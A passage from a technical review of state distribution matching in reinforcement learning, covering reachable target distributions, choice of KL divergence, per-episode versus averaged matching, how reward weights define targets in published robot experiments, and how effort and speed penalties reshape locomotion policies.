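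EVE is still far from usable on a robot hand. It requires deterministic dynamics and either the full transition table or a learned model that also covers which states lead into each state. It also evens out visits to state-action pairs, so it may cover states less evenly to make actions more varied. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest the approach could be extended to match a chosen target, but they have not done this.

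### Distributions that no policy can produce

A state distribution is reachable if some policy can produce it, given the starting state and the dynamics. The two-room robot can spend anywhere from 10% to 100% of its time in the workshop, so a target of 5% is unreachable.

In larger problems, the limits come from the fact that an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. Let d(s, a) be the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a. When episodes run forever and later steps count for less, every reachable d satisfies one equation for each state:

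Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

The left side is the total time spent in s. On the right, d₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′, and the second sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts relative to the one before. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes the equation as a conservation law for probability, in which some enters at the start and the dynamics carry the rest forward.

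Milosevic and Scherf explain that these flow constraints are linear, so with a finite number of states and actions the reachable distributions form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Any weighted average of two reachable distributions is also reachable, because the agent can choose at random between the policies that produce them at the start of each episode. For a small problem with known dynamics, a designer can therefore use standard convex optimisation to find the reachable distribution closest to a target, and so learn before training how good a match is possible.

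Searching over policies is harder because averaging policies step by step is not the same as averaging their state distributions. Hazan and colleagues give an example with two policies that each reach three final states with equal probability. Picking one of the two at the start keeps the probabilities equal, but averaging their action probabilities at every step changes them to 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. A good objective over distributions can therefore still have local optima when the search is over policies.

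Designers can easily choose an unreachable target distribution by accident. Lee and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their method with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's states from example states and rewards the agent for fooling it. They sampled the examples from their own targets, drawing most of the state's numbers independently between −10 and 10. But the Fetch arm's state includes the block's position, the gripper's position and the difference between the two, so independent draws almost always produce an impossible state. A classifier given the full state learned to separate the agent's states from the examples perfectly, and the agent could not fool it. The researchers got around this by also trying classifiers that used only a few of the numbers, such as the block's position.

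The matching algorithm gives no such warning. If the target is unreachable, training simply moves towards the closest distribution that the agent can produce.

### When the target is out of reach, the divergence decides

"Closest" depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose a robot moves between three places, A, B and C. From A it can stay or go to B, from B it always goes to C, and from C it can go to A or B. Every visit to B is followed by a visit to C, and the robot can reach C only from B, so B and C must have equal long-run shares of its time. If A's share is a, B and C each get (1 − a)/2, where a can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on the policy.

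Now suppose the designer asks for 10% of the time in A, 89% in B and 1% in C. This is impossible, and the two versions of the KL divergence disagree about the best substitute:

| Shares of A, B and C | KL(ρ \|\| p*) | KL(p* \|\| ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.346, 0.327, 0.327 | **1.24** | 0.73 |
| 0.100, 0.450, 0.450 | 1.41 | **0.57** |

The best share for A is 0.1/(0.1 + 2√(0.89 × 0.01)) ≈ 0.35 when ρ comes first, as in the objective that Lee and colleagues use, and exactly 0.10 when p* comes first.

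The pseudo-rewards show why the first robot spends so much time in A. At its solution they are −1.24 in A, +1.00 in B and −3.49 in C. Every step in B brings a step in C, and the average of those two is also −1.24, so the robot gains nothing by shifting time between A and the other two states. Because the target for C is only 1%, the penalty there outweighs the reward in B, and the robot stays in A much more than the tenth of the time the designer wanted. With p* first, errors count in proportion to the target's own probabilities, so errors in C hardly matter and the robot keeps going around the loop.

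The first version is also very sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose the designer thinks of C as "rare" and writes 0.01% instead of 1%, adding the difference to B. A's share rises from 35% to 84% with ρ first, but stays at 10% with p* first. Few designers would have a firm view on whether a rare state's probability should be 1% or 0.01%, but with ρ first that choice determines where the robot spends most of its time.

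Neither version is better in general. Retreating to A is sensible if C is a place where the robot might hurt someone, but it defeats the purpose if C is just a corridor on the way back to B. For a reachable target, both versions are zero at the same distribution, so the choice affects only how training gets there. For an unreachable target, the divergence is part of the specification, so the designer has to choose it as well as p*.

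Zhu and colleagues survey another measure, optimal transport, which is the effort of reshaping one distribution into another, as if moving sand between piles. To use it, the designer has to say how far apart the states are. Unlike the KL divergence, it still indicates how far the agent is from the target when the two distributions barely overlap. In the three-place example, the best share for A is 10% if all the places are equally far apart. If they lie along a line, with B at 0, A at 1 and C at 3, the best share for A is 98%, because moving time from A to B takes less effort than moving it from C to B.

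Some theory avoids the problem by assuming that the target is possible. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, study policies that steer the distribution of states at each moment towards a target and keep it there. One of their examples is a robot's speed, where the average does not determine how often the robot breaks a speed limit. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the best policy makes the distribution converge to the target, as measured by the KL divergence or a form of optimal transport. One condition is that the distribution stays at the target once it gets there. The three-place target does not meet this condition, because if 89% of a fleet of robots were in B now, 89% would be in C one step later.

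### Matching on average and matching in one episode

Someone who deploys a robot sees only a few episodes, not the average over episodes that ρ describes. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, show that this matters for distribution matching, although it doesn't for ordinary rewards. If d is the share of time an agent spends in each state during one episode, then

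KL( E[d] || p* ) ≤ E[ KL(d || p*) ]

The left side is the divergence of the average state distribution from the target, which the matching algorithm minimises. The right side is the divergence of each episode's distribution from the target, averaged over episodes, which is often what the designer cares about. The two sides would be equal for an ordinary reward, which is linear in d, but the KL divergence is convex, so the left side can be zero when the right side is large.

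The two-room robot's different ways of averaging 70/30 score very differently in a single episode:

| Policy | Average divergence over one episode | Over ten episodes pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Seven steps in the workshop, then three in the storeroom | 0 | 0 |
| Pick the workshop with probability 2/3 at each step | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Stay in the workshop for two-thirds of episodes, cross at once in the rest | 0.50 | 0.05 |

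The last row is the mixture that the matching algorithm found earlier after three rounds. Its state distribution matches the target exactly when averaged over episodes, but single episodes are typically further from the target, with a mean distance greater than that of a robot that never leaves the workshop, which scores 0.36.

Mutti and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a designer can lose by optimising the average when only n episodes will run. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the possible loss is largest for a system that runs once, such as a robot trained in simulation and then deployed. They also measured the loss in small examples, including one where an agent had twelve steps to match a target distribution of 1/3 and 2/3. In 1,000 runs, a policy optimised for single episodes matched the target every time, while the policy optimised for the average sometimes missed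 it.

To match the target in every episode, a policy generally has to depend on where the agent has already been. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length. With 20 states and 50 steps there are about 10⁶⁵, so the exact method that Mutti and colleagues used in their examples would not work for a robot arm.

They also suggested that the difference fades when episodes run forever. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, found this only partly true. If later steps count for less, the difference generally remains however long the episode, because the early steps always carry much of the weight. If all steps count equally, the difference disappears when the agent always ends up circulating through the same set of states. It can remain when the agent may get stuck in one of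 several separate sets, as it does after choosing RANDOM in the three-state example of Viteri and colleagues. For a fixed policy, Santos and colleagues show a lower bound on the difference that is inversely proportional to the number of episodes and depends on how much the agent's time in each state varies from run to run.

Longer episodes do not bring the agent closer to the target when it uses the mixture that the matching algorithm returns, because it keeps the policy it drew at the start. Hazan and colleagues note that a designer can convert any mixture into a single policy by giving each action in each state the frequency it has across the mixture, but this preserves only the average distribution. In the two-room example, the converted policy moves the robot into the storeroom with a small probability at each step, and the robot never comes back because none of the saved policies ever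 leaves the storeroom.

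## What distribution do weighted reward terms define?

Exponentiating a weighted sum of reward terms gives a distribution in which each term multiplies the probability density by a factor raised to the power of the term's weight. The time an agent should spend in a region depends on both these factors and the region's size. In the targets that Lee and colleagues published for their two robots, some terms are much weaker than the descriptions suggest, and one has the wrong sign.

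### Weights as exponents

Lee and colleagues treat a reward function as the logarithm of an unnormalised density. If the terms are r₁, r₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the target is

p*(s) ∝ exp( w₁r₁(s) + w₂r₂(s) + … ) = [exp r₁(s)]^w₁ × [exp r₂(s)]^w₂ × …

Training an agent doesn't require computing the exponential. The matching objective is the average of log p* plus the state entropy, and here log p* is the total reward minus a constant. Anyone who adds a state-entropy bonus to an existing reward function has therefore implicitly chosen a target distribution.

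If one state's total reward is higher than another's by δ, its density is e^δ times as high. A difference of 0.1 makes a state 1.11 times as likely, a difference of 1 makes it 2.72 times as likely, and a difference of 20, 485 million times. So the size of a reward has a fixed meaning here, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, where multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Here the same change raises the target to the tenth power, which turns a 70/30 split into 99.98/0.02.

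*State Marginal Matching with Mixtures of Policies* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019), an earlier workshop version of the same work, gives a two-state example of the contrast. The dynamics let the agent spend up to 91% of its time in state A, or up to 100% in state B. A reward maximiser spends as much time as it can in whichever state has the higher reward, however small the difference.

Adding state entropy makes the agent's behaviour change gradually with the difference in reward. If A's reward is higher by δ, the target gives A a share of 1/(1 + e^−δ), which is 52.5% when δ is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and 91% when it is 2.3. Raising δ further changes the target but not the behaviour, because no policy can spend more than 91% of its time in A. An agent that only maximises reward would spend 91% of its time in A even when δ is 0.1, compared with 52.5% for one that matches the target.

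Because the factors multiply, overlapping penalties compound. If a designer penalises both large actions and high joint speeds, and the large actions cause the high speeds, both penalties lower the density of the same movement. Each penalty may look mild when the designer tunes it alone.

### Why the size of a region matters

For the simulated Fetch arm, Lee and colleagues give the target

p*(s) ∝ exp( 20 r_goal + r_robot + 0.1 r_action )

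The middle term, r_robot, is 1 when the gripper is close to the block and 0 otherwise. Its weight is 1, so it multiplies the density of every "close" state by e, or about 2.7. The resulting share of time depends on how much of the state space counts as close. If the close region takes up a fraction f of the volume, and nothing else varies, its share is

e·f / (e·f + 1 − f)

If f is 5%, the share is 12.5%, so an agent that matched this target perfectly would keep its gripper away from the block 87.5% of the time. A reward maximiser with the same bonus and no other terms would move to the block and stay there.

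| Close region's share of the volume | Share of time with a weight of 1 | Weight needed for 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.8 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 5.1 |
| 25% | 48% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 73% | 2.2 |

The last column gives the weight w at which the odds, e^w × f/(1 − f), equal 9. A designer needs an estimate of f to choose this weight sensibly, and f is hard to guess when the state has 28 numbers.

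Designers can also easily change f by accident. The gripper counts as close when its *squared* distance to the block is below 0.1, which in this simulator means anywhere in a ball with a radius of 0.32 metres. The gripper starts each episode above the block and probably earns the bonus without moving. If the designers had meant a distance of 0.1 metres, the ball would have about a thirtieth of the volume. Suppose the larger ball fills a quarter of the space the gripper can move in. Under the target distribution, the gripper then spends 48% of its time in that ball, compared with about 2% for the smaller ball at the same weight.

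The closeness bonus also affects where the block should be, even though it depends only on the distance between the gripper and the block. Summing the density over all gripper positions gives each block position a probability proportional to 1 + 1.72f, where f is now the fraction of gripper space close to that position. Near the edge of the arm's reach, f is smaller because the gripper cannot reach part of the space around the block. If f is 25% in the middle and half that at the edge, the target makes edge positions 15% less likely than middle ones, although the stated aim was an even spread of block positions over the table.

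The workshop version uses a different closeness term, minus the squared distance between gripper and block, with an implicit weight of 1. Exponentiating this term gives a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.71 metres in each direction. At half a metre from the block, the density is still 78% of its peak, so the term does little to keep the arm "close to the object", in Lee and colleagues' words. A standard deviation of five centimetres would require a weight of 200.

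### A printed sign that reverses the target

The largest weight in the Fetch target, 20, belongs to r_goal, the term meant to keep the block on the table. The appendix defines it as

r_goal(s) = 1 − 1(block is on the table surface)

The term is 0 while the block is on the table and 1 when it is off. With a weight of +20, a state with a fallen block has e²⁰ (about 485 million) times the density of an otherwise identical state with the block on the table. In the main text, Lee and colleagues describe the opposite, a target with low probability where the block has fallen off. The printed formula contains an error, which they could fix by making the weight −20 or by defining the term as 1 on the table and 0 off it.

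The same sign error appears in another form in a caption to their training curves. The term is a sensible penalty, 0 when the block is on the table and −1 when it is off, but its weight is −20. The two minus signs cancel, so a fallen block again adds 20 to the reward. The formula in the workshop version has the right sign.

The agents may still have trained on the intended target, because what they learned depended on the sign in the code, which Lee and colleagues link from the project page. The caption suggests that the code used the intended sign. According to the caption, the exploring agents earned less from r_goal than Soft Actor-Critic did because they moved the block around more. That makes sense if knocking the block off the table lowers r_goal, but not if doing so raises r_goal.

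Apart from the sign, a weight of 20 is large enough to make fallen blocks rare. With a factor of e⁻²⁰, they would get only 0.2% of the probability even if off-table states took up a million times the volume of on-table ones. The workshop formula has no weights, so being on the table makes a state only 2.7 times as likely. The target would put the block off the table 27% of the time if the two regions were equally large, and 79% of the time if the off-table region were ten times larger, although Lee and colleagues describe the probability of off-table states as "very low".

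Fetch episodes end when the block falls, which complicates both versions. A fall takes up at most one step, so the share of time with a fallen block understates how often the block falls. An agent that dropped the block near the end of every other 50-step episode would have a fallen block in about 1% of its steps. With the intended sign, that lowers the matching objective by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Covering 22% more of the state space would raise the state entropy by about the same amount, since log 1.22 ≈ 0.2. If the agent had to drop the block that often to get the wider coverage, its objective would stay roughly the same.

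When episodes can end early, adding a constant to the reward can also change the agent's behaviour without changing the target. Adding 1 to the reward in every state multiplies every density by the same factor, so the target stays the same. In episodes of fixed length, the best policy stays the same too. But when a fall ends the episode, adding 1 per step rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and subtracting 1 per step rewards it for ending the episode sooner.

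### A slight preference for the left half

In the experiment that favoured the left half of the table, Lee and colleagues replaced r_goal with a term that gives "a slightly higher reward +0.1" on the left. The effective size of this reward depends on whether the weight of 20 still applies.

If the weight of 20 multiplies the 0.1, the left half gains 20 × 0.1 = 2 in total reward. Its density is then e² ≈ 7.4 times that of the right half, so with halves of equal size the block should be on the left 88% of the time. If 0.1 is the final amount, the factor is 1.11 and the block should be on the left 52.5% of the time. The text supports the first reading, because the new term replaces one with a weight of 20, but the word "slightly" fits the second better.

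What the experiment tested depends on which reading is correct. With an 88% target, an agent that ignored the preference and spread the block's positions evenly would miss the target by 38 percentage points. With a 52.5% target, the same agent would miss by only 2.5 points, which would make a preference for the left hard to distinguish from even coverage. If the target was 88%, the matching agent's lead over Soft Actor-Critic is evidence that a designer can steer an agent with a non-uniform target. If it was 52.5%, the lead is mostly more evidence that the agent explores widely.

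The researchers chose the settings for this experiment partly by KL(p* || ρ), but the agents train to minimise KL(ρ || p*). As the three-place example showed, the two divergences can favour different behaviour when the agent cannot reach the target distribution.

### Putting probabilities in the exponent

The hallway experiments contain a subtler mismatch between the target and the reward. Lee and colleagues describe a target with probability 1/m at the end of each of m hallways. Their printed reward is also 1/m at each end, and 0 everywhere else. After exponentiation, the ends have e^(1/m) times the density of the rest, which is a factor of 1.40 with three hallways. If the ends make up 5% of the floor, an agent that matches the distribution defined by this reward spends 6.8% of its time there and the other 93% elsewhere in the hallways.

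In practice the researchers multiplied the reward by a "reward scale", which was 25 here. Lee and colleagues list this scale next to separate coefficients for the entropy terms. If it multiplies only the reward from the target, the ends become much more attractive, but by an amount that depends on the number of hallways:

| Hallways | Density at the ends, scale 1 | Density at the ends, scale 25 | Share of time at the ends, scale 25 |
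|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 | 4,160 | 99.5% |
| 5 | 1.22 | 148 | 89% |
| 7 | 1.15 | 36 | 65% |

The densities are relative to the rest of the floor, and the last column again assumes that the ends make up 5% of the whole floor. The description of the target is the same in all three rows, but with seven hallways the agent should spend a third of its time away from the ends. This matters little for the published result, because that result is the number of ends each agent reached, not how long it stayed there.

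The mismatch would matter more if the goals were unequally likely, which the workshop version allows. Suppose two goals have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Using these probabilities as rewards and exponentiating them gives a ratio of e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1, instead of the 9 to 1 the designer wanted. With a scale of 25, the ratio becomes e²⁰ to 1. To get 9 to 1, the designer has to use the logarithm of each probability as the reward. In general, a designer who knows what share each region should have can set the reward there to the logarithm of that share minus the logarithm of the region's volume.

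### Action penalties in a target over states

The last Fetch term, r_action, is minus the squared size of the action. It appears in the formula as r_action(s), a function of the state, but the arm's 28-number state does not include the action. An agent can take different actions in the same state, so the right-hand side of the formula can have more than one value for that state. It therefore does not define a distribution over states.

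The workshop version avoids the problem by including the action in the state. The target then covers pairs of states and actions, and a penalty with weight w becomes a Gaussian with variance 1/(2w) over each number in the action. For the final version's weight of 0.1, the standard deviation would be 2.2. The standard Fetch environment limits each of the action's four numbers to between −1 and 1, so an action with all four at their limits still has 67% of the density of no action at all, and the target only weakly favors small actions. This reading holds only if the density model also measures how often the agent takes each action.

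If the action is not part of the state, the penalty is simply a cost. The agent maximises

E_ρ[log p₀(s)] + H(ρ) − λ E[ ||a||² ]

where p₀ is the target without the action term and λ is the penalty's weight. At the best policy, ρ generally differs from p₀, because the agent gives up some accuracy to save effort.

The simplest case has two states that p₀ makes equally likely. Staying in the first state requires an action of squared size c at every step, like holding a block in the air, and staying in the second requires none. If the agent spends a share x of its time in the first state, it maximises

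−λcx − x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

Setting the slope to zero gives log((1 − x)/x) = λc, so

x = 1/(1 + e^(λc))

The share is 50% when the penalty λc is zero, 27% when it is 1 and 5% when it is 3. In Fetch, the largest possible squared action is 4 and the weight is 0.1, so λc is at most 0.4 and the share would be at least 40%. That is a modest distortion, but raising the weight to 1 could lower the share to 2%.

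These shares depend on the robot as well as the formula. A stronger motor or a lighter gripper changes how large an action the robot needs to hold the block up. That changes c, and therefore the share of time the block spends in the air, even though nobody has edited the target.

An action penalty reduces the time spent in a state much less when the effort goes into reaching the state than when it goes into staying there. Suppose the two-room robot has a 50/50 target and is penalized only when it crosses between rooms. One crossing at the start of an episode gives it up to nine steps in the storeroom, so the penalty per step is only λc/9. The same calculation then gives the storeroom a share of 1/(1 + e^(λc/9)), which is 47% when λc is 1 and 42% when it is 3.

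### Joint-speed penalties

Lee and colleagues do not print the weights of the terms that discourage fast joints in the D'Claw hand, so take a squared penalty with a weight of w as an illustration. For a single joint with velocity v, the target is

p*(v) ∝ exp(−w v²)

This is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/(2w). With w = 0.5, the standard deviation is 1 radian per second.

The hand has nine joints. If their velocities are independent, the squared speeds add up to 9 on average, so the overall speed (the square root of that sum) is typically about 3. It is below 1 only 0.06% of the time, or about one step in 1,800. Complete stillness is the most likely single combination of velocities, but there are so many more ways to move that under the target distribution the hand is almost never close to still. This volume effect gets stronger with every joint. An agent that only maximised the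 reward from this penalty would keep its joints still.

The Gaussian reading requires velocities to be part of the state, but the 12 numbers in D'Claw's state include none. A speed penalty therefore only subtracts from the objective, as the action penalty does, and nothing rewards variety in speed. The agent then slows down as much as it can without losing too much coverage.

How much coverage it loses follows from a simple model. Suppose the hand turns its handle (the "valve") away from the starting angle at a steady ω radians per second, clockwise in half of the episodes and anticlockwise in the rest. Episodes last about five seconds, so it covers the angles evenly up to 5ω on each side, and the state entropy is log(10ω). If all nine joints have to move as fast as the valve, the penalty is 9wω². The hand therefore maximises

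log(10ω) − 9wω²

which is largest when ω = 1/√(18w). Reaching 180 degrees in five seconds takes 0.63 radians per second, so a weight up to 0.14 leaves full coverage intact. With a weight of 0.5, the hand turns the valve only 95 degrees each way, and with a weight of 2, only 48 degrees.

The designer of such a target has specified that all valve angles are equally likely and, separately, that the finger joints should move slowly. The dynamics connect these two terms, because the valve turns only when the fingers push it. The term that keeps joints near their starting positions is also connected to the valve angle if the fingers have to swing far to turn the valve.

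Including velocities in the state does not remove the conflict. With w = 50, each joint's velocity has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians per second. At that speed, in the same simple model, the hand can turn the valve only 29 degrees in five seconds. The hand therefore cannot reach a target that combines such slow joints with even coverage of all valve angles.

### What the entropy coefficient does to a target

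Every calculation so far assumes that the state entropy has a coefficient of 1. Designers often change it, and doing so changes the target. With an entropy coefficient of β, the objective is

E_ρ[log p*(s)] + β H(ρ) = β × ( E_ρ[log p*(s)^(1/β)] + H(ρ) )

The part in brackets is the matching objective for a different target, which is p* raised to the power 1/β and rescaled to sum to one. A coefficient of β therefore changes the best state distribution in the same way as dividing every weight by β. For the 70/30 robot, a coefficient of 2 changes the matched target to 60/40, and a coefficient of 0.5 changes it to 84/16. As β grows, the target approaches a uniform distribution. As β approaches zero, the agent spends all its time in the most likely state.

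For the D'Claw hand, Lee and colleagues report a state-entropy coefficient of 250 but no separate coefficient for the reward. If the reward coefficient is 1, a preference of 9 to 1 in the target becomes 9^(1/250), or 1.009 to 1, a split of 50.2% to 49.8%. A penalty of 20, which would nearly exclude a state with an entropy coefficient of 1, lowers the density by only 8%. The illustrative speed weight of 0.5 becomes 0.002, far too small to limit how far the hand turns the valve.

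How they chose the coefficient helps explain its size. They tried values from 1 to 1,000 and selected settings by how evenly the hand covered the valve's angles. The shaping terms hinder turning the valve, so this criterion favours coefficients that weaken them. It does not measure whether the joints moved slowly or stayed near their starting positions.

Reward scale adds another uncertainty. It was 5 for D'Claw and 0.1 for the experiment that favoured the left half of the table. Soft Actor-Critic normally multiplies the entire reward by this number to balance it against the bonus for random actions. If it multiplied the whole pseudo-reward, the balance between target and state entropy stays as printed. If it multiplied only the part that comes from the target, as the workshop version seems to suggest, the targets are different again:

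| | Scale applies to the whole pseudo-reward | Scale applies to the target's terms only |
|---|---|---|
| D'Claw: a 9 to 1 preference | 50.2% to 49.8% | 51.1% to 48.9% |
| Fetch: density factor for a fallen block (intended sign) | 0.000000002 | 0.14 |
| Fetch: density factor for a close gripper | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Fetch: block on the left, if the weight of 20 applies | 88% | 55% |

The D'Claw preference nearly disappears under both readings. In Fetch the difference is large, because the second reading turns a near-ban on fallen blocks into a moderate penalty. Under the first reading, a scale of 0.1 also makes random actions count ten times as much relative to everything else, which works against a penalty meant to keep actions small.

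A similar question arises for Count, a comparison method whose bonus for rarely visited states had a coefficient of 10 in the left-half experiment. If the weight of 20 applied and the scale did not alter the balance, Count's best policy would put the block on the left 55% of the time, and the matching agent's 88%. Yet the two methods came equally close to the target. That is easier to explain if the preference was only 52.5% to begin with, because both methods' best policies would then give a nearly even split. But this is weak evidence, because no method matched the target well.

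On a more charitable reading, some of the coefficient of 250 may correct a badly scaled density estimate and not flatten the target at all. The derivation assumes that −log q(s) accurately measures how rare a state is, but the researchers' density model uses half the squared reconstruction error instead. This treats the network's reconstructions as having a standard deviation of 1, which for a joint angle would be 57 degrees. Multiplying the error by 250 is equivalent to assuming a standard deviation of 0.063, or 3.6 degrees, which is far more plausible.

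In Fetch the coefficient is 1, so nothing compensates for the scale of the errors. If the network works in metres, an error of ten centimetres in the block's position adds only 0.005 to the reward, while keeping the gripper close adds 1. The target's terms would then dominate, and the agent would concentrate on the most likely states much more than the printed formula implies.

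## How do penalties on effort and speed change what an agent learns?

Penalties on effort and speed usually make a robot's movements smaller and smoother, which designers often need before they can run a policy on real hardware. But if the penalty's weight is too high, the robot's best policy may be to lie still, and a small increase in the weight can be enough to change the best policy from walking to lying down. Even when walking is still the best policy, a penalty can keep the robot from discovering it.

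### Why designers penalise effort

An agent with no penalty on effort will often run its motors at their limits. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain this with a result from optimal control theory. Suppose a motor command a can be anything from −1 to 1, and the robot's state changes at a rate that depends linearly on a. Let k be the future reward the robot gains per unit of a at a given moment. The best command maximizes ka minus the effort penalty. Without a penalty, the best strategy is what engineers call bang-bang control, which sets a to 1 whenever k is positive and to −1 whenever k is negative, however small k is.

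How a penalty changes the best command depends on the penalty's form. If the penalty is the absolute value of a, the motor should be off when k is between −1 and 1, and at full power otherwise. If the penalty is a², the best command is k/2, up to the motor's limit.

| Value of pushing (k) | Best command, no penalty | Penalty on size | Penalty on squared size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
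| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the squared penalty produces gentle pushes. With a weight of w, the best command is k/(2w), so doubling the weight halves the command unless the motor is already at its limit.

Seyde and colleagues tested how far this theory applies to learned policies. They compared ordinary policies with policies that could choose only the two extreme commands, using four learning algorithms on standard simulated tasks. The restricted policies did about as well on most tasks. The ordinary policies also drifted to the extreme commands, especially on a two-legged walker and a quadruped.

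Constantly switching motors between extremes can damage a real robot's hardware, waste energy and make the robot unstable, but a simulator can hide these problems. Simulated motors don't wear out, and in the same study both kinds of policy were equally robust to noisy and delayed sensors, possibly because the simulated robot's own dynamics smoothed out the jolts. A designer who wants to move a policy from simulation to hardware therefore has to add penalties for the problems the simulator leaves out.

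### What a current locomotion reward contains

Three papers list the full rewards used to train legged robots to follow velocity commands. *Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) uses one reward for up to 50 different robots, with two terms for following the command, two for staying upright and 19 penalties. Seven of the penalties apply to joint speed, joint acceleration, torque, power or abrupt changes in action. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) uses between 8 and 18 weights, depending on the robot. *MPC-Injection* (Xing, Ree and Plancher, 2026) compares a reward with 21 terms to one with two.

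| Reward | Terms | Smallest weight | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohlinger and Peters, all robots | 23 | 0.000005 | 40 |
| Sabatini and colleagues, Unitree quadrupeds | 8 | 0.00000025 | 2 |
| Sabatini and colleagues, G1 humanoid | 18 | 0.000000125 | 200 |
| Xing and colleagues, Go2 quadruped, shaped | 21 | 0.0000003 | 10 |
| Xing and colleagues, Go2 quadruped, simple | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For the G1 humanoid, the largest weight is 1.6 billion times the smallest. The terms have different units, so these ranges are less extreme than they look. In all four of the longer rewards, the smallest weight is on squared joint acceleration, which can be very large. In Bohlinger and Peters's reward, a typical joint acceleration of 500 radians per second squared subtracts 1.25, while following the command perfectly adds 3. Their largest weight, 40, applies only when joints go past their position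 limits.

Weights can be hard to compare even when they apply to the same quantity. Bohlinger and Peters average the squared accelerations over the joints, whereas the other two papers sum them. For a quadruped with 12 joints, Bohlinger and Peters' weight of 0.000005 on the average equals a weight of about 0.0000004 on the sum, which is close to the others' values.

Weights also differ between robots that do the same task. Sabatini and colleagues' weight on squared torque is 20 times smaller for the ANYmal quadrupeds than for the much lighter Unitree ones. A heavy robot needs more torque just to stand, so the Unitree weight would penalise an ANYmal far more for the same behaviour.

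### How a small change in weight can stop a robot walking

A simple example shows how a penalty can cause an abrupt change. Suppose a robot earns a reward equal to its speed v. Its effort while standing is v² + 1, where the 1 is the effort of holding itself up. Lying down takes no effort and earns nothing. With a weight of w on effort, the reward per step is

standing: v − w(v² + 1)

lying down: 0

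The best speed while standing is 1/(2w), where the slope 1 − 2wv is zero. The robot then earns 1/(4w) − w, which is positive only if w is below 0.5.

| Weight w | Best speed if standing | Reward if standing | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.40 | Moves at 5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | Moves at 2 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.23 | Moves at 1.25 |
| 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.02 | Moves at 1.02 |
| 0.51 | 0.98 | −0.02 | Lies down |
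| 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 | Lies down |

As the weight rises to 0.5, the robot's speed falls smoothly to 1, then drops to zero. The total reward changes only from 0.02 to 0 when the robot stops walking, so a designer who watched only the reward would see almost no change.

No weight makes the robot walk at a speed between 0 and 1. A designer who wants a speed of 0.5 might set w to 1, since 1/(2w) is then 0.5, but the robot would lie down. Slow walking is inefficient here because the effort per unit of distance is v + 1/v, which is lowest at a speed of 1, where it equals 2. Each unit of distance adds 1 to the reward, and the effort penalty subtracts at least 2w, so when w is above 0.5, walking at any speed lowers the total reward.

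Suppose a policy earns task reward R and takes effort E. Its total reward is R − wE, where w is the weight on the effort penalty. As w increases, the agent switches to policies that take less effort. The switch is gradual if there are good policies at every level of effort in between, and abrupt if the intermediate policies all earn too little task reward for the effort they take.

The threshold also depends on how much effort the robot needs to hold itself up. If that effort is c instead of 1, the robot lies down when w exceeds 1/(2√c). At w = 0.4, the robot in the table walks at a speed of 1.25, but a robot with c = 4 lies down because its threshold is 0.25.

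This assumes an agent that only maximises reward. If its objective also included a state-entropy term, the agent would divide its time between standing and lying down, both above and below the threshold.

### When falling over is the better option

When a fall ends the episode and penalties make the reward negative at most steps, the robot can get a higher total reward by falling on purpose. Suppose it gets −0.5 per step while upright, an episode lasts up to 100 steps, and a fall gives −10. Staying up for the whole episode gives −50, so the best policy is to fall immediately. Staying up is better only when fewer than 20 steps remain.

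How well a larger penalty for falling solves this problem depends on the discount γ. Sabatini and colleagues subtract 200 from the reward when a humanoid falls. If a robot loses c per step indefinitely, its total discounted loss is c/(1 − γ), so falling is better when c exceeds 200(1 − γ). The researchers used a γ of 0.97 with one training algorithm and 0.99 with another. The thresholds are therefore losses of 6 and 2 per step, so the same reward function can make falling worthwhile under one algorithm and not under the other.

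Bohlinger and Peters avoid the problem by replacing any negative total with zero and then adding a small bonus for staying upright, so the robot never gains by ending an episode early. But once the total reaches zero, the penalties stop working, and moving more violently doesn't reduce the robot's reward any further. Their weight of 20 on deviations from the robot's normal pose is large enough that a typical deviation of about 22 degrees per joint cancels the entire reward for following commands.

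### Penalties that hide a better policy

In the examples so far, the penalty changes which policy is best. A penalty can also make the best policy harder to find without changing which policy that is.

In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) show the effect of an effort penalty on a simulated pendulum that has to balance upright. The cost at each step is the squared angle from upright plus w times the squared torque. The controller applies a torque of θ times the angle, and θ is its only parameter, so they could plot average cost against θ. They used 200-step episodes that started from ten different angles.

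The cost is lowest at a θ of about −0.1, where the torque is just enough to counter gravity near the top. It dips again near θ = 0, where the controller does almost nothing and lets the pendulum hang. This second dip is a false optimum because small changes to θ raise the cost, although a much better value exists.

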